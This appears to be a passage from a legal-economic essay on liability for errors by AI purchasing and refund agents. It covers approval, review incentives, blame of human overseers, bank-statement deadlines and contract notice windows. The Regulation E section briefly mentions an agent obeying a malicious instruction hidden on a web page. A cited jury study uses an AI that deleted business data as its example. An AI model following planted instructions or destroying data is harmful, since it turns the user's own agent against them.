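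The test of expectation is objective, so it depends on what a firm could reasonably have expected, whatever anyone there actually thought. UNCITRAL judges this in the light of all the circumstances at the time of the action, and at Ashby those included a screen showing forty boxes. The test treats a clerk who read the screen the same as one who didn't, because both could have read it, but it probably still distinguishes Ashby from Birch. To treat the two firms alike, a court would have to decide that a reasonable firm in Birch's place would have looked, perhaps because firms in the trade usually confirm large orders.

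Approval can also affect what the supplier should have known. If Ashby's order arrived marked as confirmed by a person, the supplier had less reason to suspect a mistake. If the approval stayed inside Ashby's system, the supplier had the same information about both firms.

The American law of mistake treats Ashby less harshly. Courts generally presume that people know the contents of what they sign, which counts against a clerk who never read the order. But a clerk who glanced at the screen and misread 40 as 4 held the kind of mistaken belief that courts recognize in clerical error cases. Birch can rely only on its general trust in the agent, because nobody there saw the order.

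The purchasing firm gains $200 a month by checking every order at an 80 percent detection rate, but losing even a weak defense can cancel that gain. If the firm could escape 5 percent of its $4,000 in monthly losses only when nobody had approved the orders, approving them would cost it the same $200. Checking only the 100 largest orders would still save money unless the firm could otherwise escape about two-thirds of the losses on them. That is unlikely because most wrong orders don't look suspicious enough to give the firm a defense.

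### Approving an order after it has gone out

Approval can also come later, for example when a manager goes through the week's log and ticks "reviewed" beside the forty boxes. A supplier might argue that the tick ratified the order. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), another of the American Law Institute's summaries of case law, a person ratifies an act by showing that they accept it or by behaving in a way that reasonably suggests they do. The act then binds them as if they had authorized it from the start.

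Ratification matters most where the user could otherwise argue that the agent exceeded its authority. If courts borrowed from the law of agency, as Kerr suggests, Ashby might argue that it had limited the agent to ten boxes, and a manager's tick would weaken that argument. Courts would first have to extend the doctrine, because the Restatement does not count a computer program as a legal agent. But they could apply it directly if the provider was the user's legal agent.

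A person who did not know the important facts generally has not ratified anything. But the Restatement's commentary allows a court to find that someone took the risk of not knowing, if they had seen enough to make a reasonable person investigate and approved anyway. A manager who ticks off 250 orders at once without reading them is more exposed to that finding than one who never opens the log, at least until the firm starts using the bearings.

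### Finding a breach that nobody else would have found

A review can also uncover a wrong that the firm then has to pay for. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, analyzed this problem for companies that are strictly liable for their employees' crimes. Monitoring deters some employees, so the company has fewer crimes to answer for, but it also produces evidence that makes the authorities more likely to learn of the crimes that still occur. When the company expects this evidence to cost it more than the deterrence saves, strict liability gives it a reason not to monitor.

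Suppose a firm's agent handles 1,000 refund requests a month and refuses ten of them in breach of consumer law. Each breach costs the firm $5,000 if it comes to light, but only one in ten does, because customers seldom know their rights. A review would prevent five of the breaches, but it would also leave notes about the other five, which a customer's lawyer could demand in a lawsuit.

| | Breaches a month | Chance that each comes to light | Expected penalties |
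|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 10% | $5,000 |
| Review that leaves little evidence | 5 | 15% | $3,750 |
| Review that leaves a lot of evidence | 5 | 30% | $7,500 |

A review that prevents half the breaches lowers the firm's penalties only if it less than doubles the chance that each remaining breach is discovered. In the last row, review halves the number of unlawful refusals customers face, but the firm pays $2,500 more, plus the reviewer's wages, so it spends least by not reviewing.

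This argument applies only when an error would otherwise stay hidden from outsiders and would make the firm liable to someone if it came out. It doesn't apply to the wrong bearings, because the firm learns about those when the box arrives, and the loss already falls on the firm. Nor does it apply when the agent pays a supplier $400 too much. Nobody else may ever notice the overpayment, but discovering it doesn't give anyone a claim against the firm. Breaches of consumer, privacy or employment law often meet both conditions. Under Article 10 of the Model Law, a party does not escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because it used an automated system.

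Software differs from Arlen's employees in two ways that have opposite effects on a firm's incentive to review. An employee who knows that someone is watching may be deterred from committing a crime, but a refund agent won't behave better because a manager reads its log on Friday. Review reduces the agent's breaches only if the reviewer stops them in time or the firm fixes the agent. Agents also usually record what they do automatically, and if the log already contains everything a customer's lawyer would need, a reviewer's notes add less to the firm's risk. The firm might then be more tempted to log less than to skip the review.

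The obvious response is for lawmakers to penalize firms less if they try to prevent wrongdoing. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) observed that American criminal law in particular was already moving that way.

### Blame for the person who signed off

Approval may harm the clerk more than the firm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how human operators are blamed for the failures of automated systems they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in Elish's examples the operator takes the blame, which protects the machine's reputation.

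During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. No instrument in the control room directly showed the level of the reactor's cooling water, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the newspapers' account left out the designers and managers who had put them in that position.

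Operators don't always get the blame when a machine fails. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only if patients complained of pain, and the manufacturer got most of the blame. One difference Elish draws between this case and Three Mile Island is what the operators could see. A user whose agent acts without requesting approval is closer to the Therac technicians, while a user who had an approval screen is closer to the Three Mile Island operators, even if the screen showed too little to reveal the error.

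A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the automatic braking built in by Volvo was disabled. Elish wrote before the case ended. Prosecutors later said they found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was not blameless, having reportedly been watching a video.

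Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is. Experiments provide some support for it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people hold a person more responsible for a bad outcome when the person worked with an AI than with another human. *Don't blame me* (2026) studied the overseers' own sense of responsibility. Participants supervised an automated system while an AI limited them to one, two, four or six possible responses. Those left with one response felt less responsible if a crash occurred. A clerk whose only realistic option is "approve" may therefore feel little responsibility for an order that others will blame on the clerk.

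Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had caused harm, such as an AI that deleted business data. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. About 36 percent assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not legally be at fault and had them divide the fault again. In 48 of 97 such judgments, the user's share became noticeably larger. Most of those increases were no more than the user's proportional part of the fault taken off the AI, but in 16 of 95 judgments the increase was larger than that. The study didn't compare users who had checked the AI's work with users who hadn't, so it doesn't show whether checking increases a user's share of the blame.

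### Doctors who disagree with the machine

Studies of medical malpractice come closer to the clerk's choice, because they vary whether the human followed the AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer showed 2,000 American adults a case in which a dose of chemotherapy harmed a cancer patient (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a much larger one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

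Doctors who accepted the AI's recommendation of a standard treatment scored 5.77, and those who rejected it scored 3.87. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, doctors who accepted it scored 5.09, and those who rejected it scored 4.55. So doctors gained no protection by rejecting the AI's advice, even when they gave the standard treatment instead.

The penalty for disagreeing with the AI may have shrunk since. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with data from 2023 and 2024. Among Americans, the gap between ratings for accepting and rejecting standard advice was 0.71 points, down from 1.90 in the original. For unusual advice, the two ratings were statistically equivalent. German doctors, whose colleagues advise courts in malpractice cases, also rated accepting standard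 advice higher than rejecting it, by 6.03 to 5.31.

Radiologists face a choice more like reviewing an order. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who told more than 1,300 people about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some participants read that an AI had also missed it, and others that the AI had found it. Some also learned how often the AI was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

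| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1 percent of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists looked considerably worse when they disagreed with an AI that turned out to be right than when they had no AI. Agreeing with an AI that turned out to be wrong did them no measurable harm, and may have helped them in the brain bleed case when participants knew that the AI was usually right.

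A purchasing clerk who approves a wrong order is like the radiologist who agreed with a mistaken AI. The clerk can say that the agent is right 99 times in 100. A clerk who stops a correct order and halts a production line can't use that excuse, because the agent was right. If managers think like these participants, a clerk worried about blame should approve when in doubt. The comparison is loose, since managers aren't jurors and a late delivery is far less serious than brain damage. But Grayson Baird, another of the researchers, described the same pressure on radiologists in Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), saying that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are too severe. Baird expects patients to undergo unnecessary tests as a result.

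Hindsight makes the reviewer's position worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once an abnormality has been pointed out to jurors and they can see it, it is hard to persuade them that a trained specialist could excusably have missed it. A wrong quantity on an approval screen will look just as obvious to anyone who already knows it was wrong.

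But a better procedure can protect the reviewer. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up by the same researchers, in which 282 participants judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (about 75 percent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the lower figure is close to the earlier one for radiologists who had no AI.

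So more visible checking reduced the blame, even though the radiologist still got it wrong. A clerk could do something similar by writing down the expected part and quantity before opening the agent's order. This takes longer than a glance, so a firm might reserve it for large orders. Sánchez reports related advice that doctors should record a reason, other than the AI having made it, for accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation.

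### Adding a person to avoid a rule

Some rules encourage firms to involve a person in decisions, whether or not that person reviews anything. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This could cover an agent's rejection of a loan application, but not its order for bearings. The article has exceptions, including one for explicit consent.

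Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender could pay someone to click "confirm" on every rejection and then argue that a human made the decision. European data protection authorities wrote in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that firms cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. They require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

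Courts have also given little weight to token human review. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case in which Uber had deactivated drivers whom its software flagged for fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement not much more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for banks, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score automatically can itself be a decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Having a bank employee at the end of the process therefore doesn't necessarily take the decision outside the article. In 2025 Britain, which has its own version of the GDPR, passed legislation defining a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement.

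These responses mean that rubber-stamping brings no legal benefit under Article 22, provided that someone can prove it happened. Approval figures alone can't prove it, since even a perfect reviewer would confirm nearly all of an accurate agent's decisions. The regulator or the rejected applicant would need to know what the reviewer could see, how long they spent on each case and whether they were free to disagree, and the lender holds most of that evidence.

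### What not looking costs

Users may be tempted not to check if checking can hurt them. American law limits this through the doctrine of willful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to search for patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court treated the company as if it had known about the competitor's patent. Under the court's test, a person is willfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

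The doctrine of willful blindness covers only part of the problem. A manager whose agent makes 1,000 decisions a month with a 1 percent error rate can be almost certain that some are wrong, but has no reason to think that any particular one is. Switching off the log could count as a deliberate step, but leaving it unread probably would not, since the court required more than recklessness or negligence. The doctrine also matters only where liability depends on knowledge. Under strict liability, the firm that refuses refunds owes the penalty whether or not it knew. Not looking lowers the chance that anyone finds out, and the doctrine doesn't change that.

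A stronger reason to check is that software tends to repeat its errors, so finding one early can prevent many more. Suppose the ten unlawful refusals a month all come from one faulty instruction. If nobody reviews the refunds for a year, the firm commits 120 breaches, and at a one-in-ten chance of discovery it expects to pay $60,000. If a review finds the fault after the first month and the firm corrects it, there are only ten breaches. Even if all ten are discovered, the firm pays $50,000. Over two years, the review would save it $70,000. Arlen's problem is therefore most serious for scattered errors with no common cause to fix.

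Checking a purchase before the order goes out can prevent a dispute. If Ashby's clerk had read the screen and cancelled the forty boxes, the firm would not have needed a defense. Approval weakens the firm's legal position only when the clerk misses an error, so it does the most harm to a firm whose clerk approves every order without reading it. That firm gives up whatever defenses it had against all ten of its wrong orders each month.

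## Deadlines that pay users to check afterwards

Ashby weakened its defense when its clerk approved the order for forty boxes of bearings, while Birch kept its defense because nobody there looked at the order. A notice window can remove Birch's advantage. Suppose the supplier cancels any mistaken order reported within three days, and none after that. If neither firm reports the mistake by then, both must take the boxes, whether a clerk approved the order or never saw it. Birch gains nothing by not looking, and either firm can get out of the order by catching the mistake in time.

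A cancellation window also makes it worthwhile to check after the agent has acted. A clerk who reads Monday's log on Friday and finds that the firm has lost $400 can get most of the money back if the window is still open, but can only learn of the loss if orders can't be cancelled. The agent doesn't have to wait for approval before acting. American banking law has long used such deadlines, so it offers some evidence of how they work.

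### Reading the bank statement

When a bank pays a forged check, it normally has to refund the customer. Section 4-406 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model commercial law that the states have enacted, reduces that protection for customers who don't read their statements. *Customer's duty to discover and report unauthorized signature or alteration* (New Mexico Statutes, 2018), one state's version with the drafters' official comments, requires customers to examine a statement with reasonable promptness and promptly report any forgery they should reasonably have found. If they don't, the bank can refuse the refund by proving that the failure caused it a loss, for instance because the forger still had the money when the customer should have reported the forgery but has since spent it.

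The rule is harsher when the same person forges several checks. The customer gets a reasonable time, at most 30 days, to examine the first statement and report the forgery. If the customer misses that deadline, the bank can refuse to refund any further checks by the same forger that it pays in good faith from then until the customer reports.

Suppose a bookkeeper forges a $1,000 check on the 15th of every month, starting in January, and the January statement arrives on February 1. If a court allows the full 30 days, an owner who reports the forgery by early March gets everything back. An owner who first notices at the end of June loses the $4,000 from March to June, and would lose another $1,000 for each further month without checking. That owner can still recover the January and February checks, unless the delay caused the bank a loss on those too.

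The drafters explained that a forger who gets away with it once can do it again, and that one of the best ways to limit the damage is for the customer to read the bank statement promptly. A similar argument applies to software that repeats a faulty instruction until somebody notices.

The customer doesn't always bear the whole loss. If the bank failed to use ordinary care and this substantially contributed to the loss, a court divides the loss according to how much each side's failure contributed. If the court put a quarter of the responsibility on the bank, the customer would get back $1,000 of the $4,000. After one year, however, the customer can't claim for a forgery, regardless of how careful either side was.

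Up to that point, a customer who read the statement promptly but could not reasonably have spotted the forgery has done what section 4-406 requires. Few of the rules on agents' mistakes treat a careful buyer this well.

But under the section, a bank that doesn't return the checks need only list each one's number, amount and date, not who received the money. The drafters accepted that this might not be enough for customers who keep no records of their own, because accommodating those who do made the system cheaper for everyone. A clerk who reads an agent's log without the original requests has the same difficulty as a customer without records. Banks don't have to look at signatures, provided their procedures are reasonable and comparable banks nearby do the same.

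In *Associated Home & RV Sales v. Bank of Belen* (2013), a New Mexico company lost money even though its managers checked its bank statements. An employee hired to help with the bookkeeping forged 211 checks over 18 months. The bank handed the monthly statements, with copies of the checks, directly to that employee. According to the case notes in New Mexico Statutes, senior officers reviewed the statements afterwards and had an opportunity to detect the forgeries, but the company didn't report them until 18 months after the first statement that showed one.

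The one-year limit barred claims for the oldest forgeries, but the company could still pursue the bank over the more recent ones because it had evidence that the bank had also been careless. The bank had allegedly broken a promise not to cash certain checks unless an officer presented them, and had accepted signatures that didn't match the ones on file. The deadline had given the officers a reason to find the forgeries, but it couldn't make them better at spotting them.

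### Fifty dollars, five hundred, or everything

Regulation E sets similar deadlines for consumers' debit cards and electronic transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, gives worked examples in *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it owes at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500. If a statement shows an unauthorized transfer and the consumer doesn't report it within 60 days of the bank sending the statement, there is no limit on what they can owe for transfers after those 60 days that a report would have prevented.

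In one of the CFPB's examples, a consumer learns on Monday that a card is gone but doesn't report it until Friday. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The consumer owes $50 of the first amount and $450 of the second. If the thief had taken the $600 on Tuesday and the $100 on Thursday, the consumer would owe only $150, because the thief would have taken most of the money before the two days were up. As with repeated forgeries, the consumer pays mainly for losses that an earlier report could have stopped.

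The liability limits stay the same even if the consumer was careless beforehand, for example by writing the PIN on the card, and a bank can't raise them in its terms. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that a bank can't hold consumers liable at all unless it has told them what their liability is, whom to notify and which days count as business days.

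Only the 60-day deadline penalizes people for not checking their statements, because it starts when the bank sends the statement, whether or not anyone reads it. The two-day period starts when the consumer learns of the theft, and the CFPB accepts that receiving a statement doesn't prove that the consumer knew what was in it. Someone who never opens the banking app, finds out three weeks later and reports the theft at once owes at most $50, while someone who saw it on the first day and put off calling may owe $500.

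### Is the agent's purchase unauthorized?

This helps a shopper whose agent bought the wrong filter only if the payment counts as unauthorized, which remains unsettled. Regulation E excludes from that category payments by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" the card or code. If the exclusion covers software, telling the bank that the agent no longer has permission would protect the shopper only against later payments.

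According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (last updated on this point in June 2021), consumers who are deceived into giving out account details have not "furnished" them. That answer would presumably cover a fake shopping agent that tricks someone into entering a card number. A genuine agent that obeys a malicious instruction hidden on a web page is harder to classify, because the consumer willingly gave the card number to the agent but not to the attacker.

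Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, finds that EU consumer law also gives little specific guidance on who should pay when an agent buys the wrong product or exceeds a spending limit, and lists as an open question whether the rules on unauthorized payments are adequate.

Users would have a weak reason to supervise, whether or not their agent's purchases count as authorized under Regulation E. If the purchases do, the shopper gains nothing under the rule by reporting a mistake quickly. If they don't, the shopper has a strong reason to read each statement within 60 days, but little reason to set a sensible spending limit first, because carelessness doesn't increase what they owe.

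### A committee on checks and wires

The bank rules may soon change. *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced a joint committee of the Uniform Law Commission and the American Law Institute on losses from fraudulent checks and wire transfers. The committee will study the relevant articles of the UCC "on a fast track" and may draft amendments. The Uniform Law Commission also drafted UETA, under its older name.

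John McGarvey, who chairs the commission's UCC committee and had pushed for the project, explained the reasons for it in *Exploding Check Fraud* (2026), an article from his law firm, MPM. Banks' reports of suspected check fraud rose by nearly 500 percent in five years, although Americans write only a fifth as many checks as they did 30 years ago. The last significant amendments date from 1990.

McGarvey's list of possible changes mostly concerns banks. It includes a fixed period for refunding a customer with an apparently valid claim, a reasonable deadline for answering claims about altered checks, and incentives to use fraud-detection software. It does not include customers' deadlines for reading their statements. If the committee follows the list, it will make companies that can buy detection software do more of the work of finding fraud, and AI agents will benefit only indirectly.

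Wire transfers are a closer parallel to a firm's purchasing agent. According to *Small World, Big Schemes* (Hytken, 2026), a payment order counts as authorized if the customer authorized it or is "otherwise bound by it under the law of agency". In one case, fraudsters tricked a company's employees into sending transfers, and the court held the company to the transfers because the employees had authority to send them. A court willing to compare software with an employee might treat an agent that falls for a fake invoice in much the same way. Wire transfers also have a notice deadline, but the reward for meeting it is modest. A customer with a right to a refund must give notice within 90 days or lose the interest on the refund.

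Congress seems unlikely to help customers who were tricked into authorizing a payment. In July, Pape (2026, *GOP fraud plan*) reported that the Republican majority on the House Financial Services Committee had declined to make banks bear losses from such scams.

### Four versions of one contract term

Firms that trade through agents can write a notice window into their contracts without waiting for legislation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner offer four versions in their draft model terms for the European Law Institute. The draft is dated May 28, 2026, and the institute has not approved it. According to the institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, the project is scheduled to run until March 2027 and is also meant to produce terms for consumer contracts.

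MCT4, the attribution term, starts from the usual rule that whoever uses an automated system bears the legal effects of what it does. Its four options differ in how a user can avoid those effects when there is an "unexpected outcome".

| Option | What the user must do to escape | If the user stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing, if the action meets the contract's definition of unexpected | The user is not bound |
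| B | Object promptly and get the other party to agree | The user is bound |
| C | Give prompt notice, with a right to accept the action instead | The term provides no consequence |
| D | Give prompt notice | The user is bound |

Under option A, the firm with forty boxes has no reason to check quickly, because it can discover the problem months later and still refuse the order. Until then, the supplier doesn't know whether the sale will stand. Option B gives the firm a reason to check, but the reward depends on the supplier, who may prefer to keep the sale. Option B might work between companies that want to keep trading with each other.

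Option C requires notice but sets no penalty for silence, so the parties could argue over what silence meant. Option D removes that doubt by requiring a firm that doesn't promptly report an unexpected order to go through with it, as if the order had been expected.

Option D also puts Ashby and Birch in nearly the same position, though this depends on how their contracts define an unexpected outcome. If the supplier contract limits orders to ten boxes, an order for forty is unexpected whether or not a clerk approved it. If the contract defines an unexpected outcome by what the parties could reasonably expect, the supplier can again cite Ashby's approval.

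The draft doesn't specify how many days "prompt" notice allows or when they start. If they start only when the firm discovers the mistake, a firm that never reads its log never runs out of time. Regulation E's two-day limit has the same weakness, as does UETA's section 10(2), on individuals' mistakes. To reward checking, the parties would have to count from the order, or from when the firm could see it in a log.

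### Confirming and objecting

Under article 6 of the European Law Institute's 2025 rules for consumers, as the institute summarizes it, the company that supplies the agent must build in either a confirmation model or an objection model, or let consumers opt out entirely. In an earlier study for the same project, the *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making*, the institute connected this kind of control with attribution, reasoning that consumers need to keep overall control of their digital assistants because they answer for what the assistants do.

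Under a confirmation model, such as ChatGPT Wallet's, the purchase waits until the consumer says yes. Under an objection model, it goes ahead unless the consumer says no. Amazon's Auto Buy is close to this, since it gives the shopper 24 hours to cancel. A shopper who ignores every message gets no gloves under the confirmation model and possibly the wrong gloves under the objection model. The confirmation model therefore protects people who don't respond, but not those who tap "yes" without reading. Objecting takes some effort, so an objection is much better evidence than a "yes" that somebody looked.

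Busch suggests that the law could give consumers less protection when they confirm each purchase, because they get a final chance to catch a bad decision. But that chance helps only consumers who use it. In the experiments on reviewing agents' work, people who were asked for a decision each time still missed many errors, so an approval screen may be a poor reason to take away a consumer's right to object later.

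EU consumers can already withdraw from many online purchases within a set period without giving a reason, and the rules on online contracts now include a withdrawal button. Busch points out that an agent connected directly to a shop's software never encounters a button, and raises the possibility of a "withdrawal API" that would let software withdraw from a purchase. The agent's user would then have a set period to cancel without proving that anything went wrong.

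### How long to leave the window open

The length of the cancellation window matters as much to the purchasing firm as whether there is one. Suppose suppliers accept cancellations for a week after each order, before they deliver, and charge $50 each time. If the clerk checks every order at $3 each and catches 80 percent of the errors, the firm saves $350 on each of eight errors, or $2,800, but spends $3,000 on checking. Even this small fee makes checking every order unprofitable, although checking only the 100 largest would still gain the firm about $1,420 a month.

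The week offsets this by letting the clerk read about 250 orders together on a Friday, with the requests alongside, so two orders for the same part will appear in the same list. If this cuts the cost of checking to $2 per order, checking every order gains the firm $800 a month.

A much longer window could make the firm check less. Suppose it lasts until a month after delivery and returns are free. Six of the ten wrong orders might become obvious when someone opens the box. The firm would send those back without paying a clerk to find them, and only the $1,600 of losses from the other four would still be at risk. Checking every order would save at most $1,280 of that and cost at least $2,000, so the firm would stop checking. Its suppliers would then pay for returns that an early check could have prevented.

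Sellers also need to know when a sale is final. A supplier who ships before the window closes may have to take the goods back, and one who waits delays every order, including the 990 correct ones. If a day's delay costs the two companies $5 per order, waiting a day on all 1,000 orders costs $5,000, which is more than the wrong orders cost. Amazon's 24-hour window probably costs less, because many shoppers who set a price alert months ago are in no hurry. Section 4-406 makes a similar compromise over a longer period, with a one-year limit after which customers can no longer dispute old checks with the bank.

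A longer reporting period also gives fast software more time to repeat a fault. The drafters of section 4-406 raised the period for repeated forgeries from 14 to 30 days because customers had many more checks to go through. If a faulty instruction makes an agent order an unneeded $400 box every hour, 30 days without anyone looking at the log would produce 720 boxes and a loss of $288,000. Looking at the log daily would limit this to 24 boxes and $9,600. A supplier who had promised to take back anything reported within 30 days could face the full $288,000.

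The parties could therefore limit the window by number or value as well as by time, for instance by letting the buyer return at most 20 boxes ordered through the same fault. They could also stop the agent before the loss grows. Busch proposes "circuit-breakers" that require a person to confirm again above a certain transaction value or for certain kinds of product. A limit on each transaction wouldn't stop a hundred mistaken purchases of $90, so the agent would also need a limit on its total spending.

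### Regretting a good order

Suppose the firm's agent correctly buys a box of bearings for $1,000, and two days later another supplier offers the same box for $800. The firm can save $200 if it's allowed to cancel by claiming that the agent made a mistake. The supplier can't see the agent's instructions, so it can't easily tell a real error from a change of mind. Suppliers who expect such claims will raise their prices for every customer whose agent can cancel, including the honest ones.

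A bank faces less of this problem with forged checks, because it can compare the signature with the one on file. For agents' orders, the problem depends largely on which definition of an unexpected outcome the parties choose from the draft by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner. If the contract itself limits orders to ten boxes, both sides can see that forty is too many. But a wrong part in a normal quantity is within that limit, so the firm would have to keep it. A definition based on the settings the user chose would cover more of the firm's wrong orders, but the best evidence of those settings is on the firm's own system.

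A cancellation fee discourages false claims without requiring anyone to prove what the agent was told. With a $50 fee, the firm would still cancel to save $200 but not to save $40. A $200 fee would remove the gain from cancelling to save $200, but it would also halve what the clerk saves by catching a $400 error. The parties can instead require evidence with the notice, such as the original request and the agent's log. An honest firm could provide both with little effort if its agent recorded them automatically.

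A seller could also abuse the deadline. A supplier who realizes on the first day that forty boxes must be a mistake might say nothing and wait for the window to close. Regulation E partly addresses this problem for banks. A bank may be treated as having received notice once it knows of circumstances that would lead it to reasonably believe a transfer was unauthorized, even if the consumer hasn't reported it. A contract could apply the same rule to suppliers, so that a supplier who already knew of the mistake couldn't rely on the buyer's silence.

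### People who never open the statement

A deadline can reward only users who check before it passes. Section 4-406 relies on customers reading their statements, but its drafters cited no figures on how many do. If half of an agent's users checked their own purchases in time and found 40 percent of the errors in them, the rule would let users reverse 20 percent of all errors. Users who missed the deadline or overlooked the error would bear the other 80 percent.

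Many households would gain little by checking their agent's purchases. An agent that makes 50 purchases a year and gets 1 percent of them wrong, at a loss of $90 each time, costs its user an average of $45 a year. A user who spent a minute checking each purchase and caught 60 percent of the errors would save $27 a year for 50 minutes' work. Some people would think that worthwhile, but many would reasonably ignore the messages and accept an occasional wrong purchase.

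People who miss a deadline may also have good reasons. Regulation E requires banks to extend its periods for consumers who were in the hospital or traveling for a long time, and it lets someone else give notice on the consumer's behalf. A one-day window for an agent's purchases would need exceptions like these more often than a 60-day one, and each exception would make the seller wait longer to learn whether the sale was final.

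Users could instead have a second program compare each purchase with the original request and report any difference to the seller before the deadline. This would help people who never check their purchases, if the law or the contract accepted notice from software. The same program could also report orders as mistakes just because the price had since fallen, so sellers would probably insist on evidence before accepting its notices.

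## Giving credit for supervision that can be shown to work

A notice window rewards a user who finds an error in time, but not one who checks carefully and still misses it. Lawmakers could instead offer a supervision credit, which would reduce what a user owes if the user can show that its supervision is effective. Someone else would have to bear the amount credited, and the credit would have to depend on something harder to fake than an approval.

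### Who pays for the credit

Suppose the purchasing firm's clerk catches 80 percent of the wrong orders, and a court rewards the firm by forgiving half of the $800 it still loses each month. The firm's suppliers then lose that $400 a month instead. They did nothing wrong, and because they can't see how the clerk works, they can't charge careless customers more.

The firm doesn't need this credit. Under a strict rule, it already saves $400 for each error the clerk catches. If the court forgave half the loss from missed errors, catching an error would save the firm only $200.

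A fine goes to the state, so a judge can reduce it without leaving anyone uncompensated. If a court halved an injured customer's compensation because the company had a good clerk, the customer would be in the suppliers' position. But American courts sometimes add punitive damages on top of compensation, and they could reduce those. *Testing Compliance* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2020) mentions a proposal to let companies use their compliance programs (internal systems for preventing and detecting violations) as a defense to punitive damages.

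Someone could also agree to pay for the credit. For example, an insurer might charge a firm less if it could verify that the firm's clerk finds most errors.

### Two fines instead of one

A credit is also most useful when the penalty is a fine, because a firm that looks for its own violations may help the authorities find them. Arlen identified this problem in 1994. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) proposed solving it by keeping strict liability but setting two levels of fine.

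In their example, five employees break the law if the firm doesn't monitor them, and the authorities discover one violation in five. If the firm does monitor, only three employees break the law, but the authorities discover half of the violations. The firm can therefore expect to pay one fine if it doesn't monitor and one and a half if it does. Raising the fine doesn't help, because it raises both totals by the same proportion.

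Suppose each violation does $10,000 of harm. Monitoring costs $8,000 and prevents $20,000 of harm, so it is worthwhile for society. Arlen and Kraakman would set the fine at the harm from a violation divided by the chance of discovering it. A firm that monitored properly would be fined $20,000, while a firm that didn't would be fined $50,000 because its violations are less likely to be discovered.

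| | Firm doesn't monitor | Firm monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 5 | 3 |
| Violations discovered, on average | 1 | 1.5 |
| Firm's total cost with one fine of $50,000 | $50,000 | $83,000 |
| Firm's total cost with a $20,000 fine for firms that monitor | $50,000 | $38,000 |

On average, the lower fine still makes the firm pay for the harm its employees do. The firm therefore has a reason to do less of a harmful activity, which is the advantage of a strict rule that Shavell described. A complete defense for firms that supervise well would remove that reason.

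The two fines can also encourage a firm to report what it finds. If the authorities have an 80 percent chance of discovering a violation that the firm already knows about, keeping quiet costs the firm $40,000 on average, while reporting costs $20,000. Arlen and Kraakman would often give separate credit for monitoring and for reporting. A firm that could earn the credit only by doing both might stop monitoring if it feared that its staff wouldn't report.

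The same method works for the agent that unlawfully refuses ten refunds a month. Review halved those breaches, but the review notes could triple the chance that each one came to light. If a firm that reviewed paid a third of the usual $5,000 penalty, each breach would still cost it $500 on average. The firm would expect to pay $2,500 a month in penalties with review and $5,000 without, so it would review as long as reviewing cost less than $2,500 a month.

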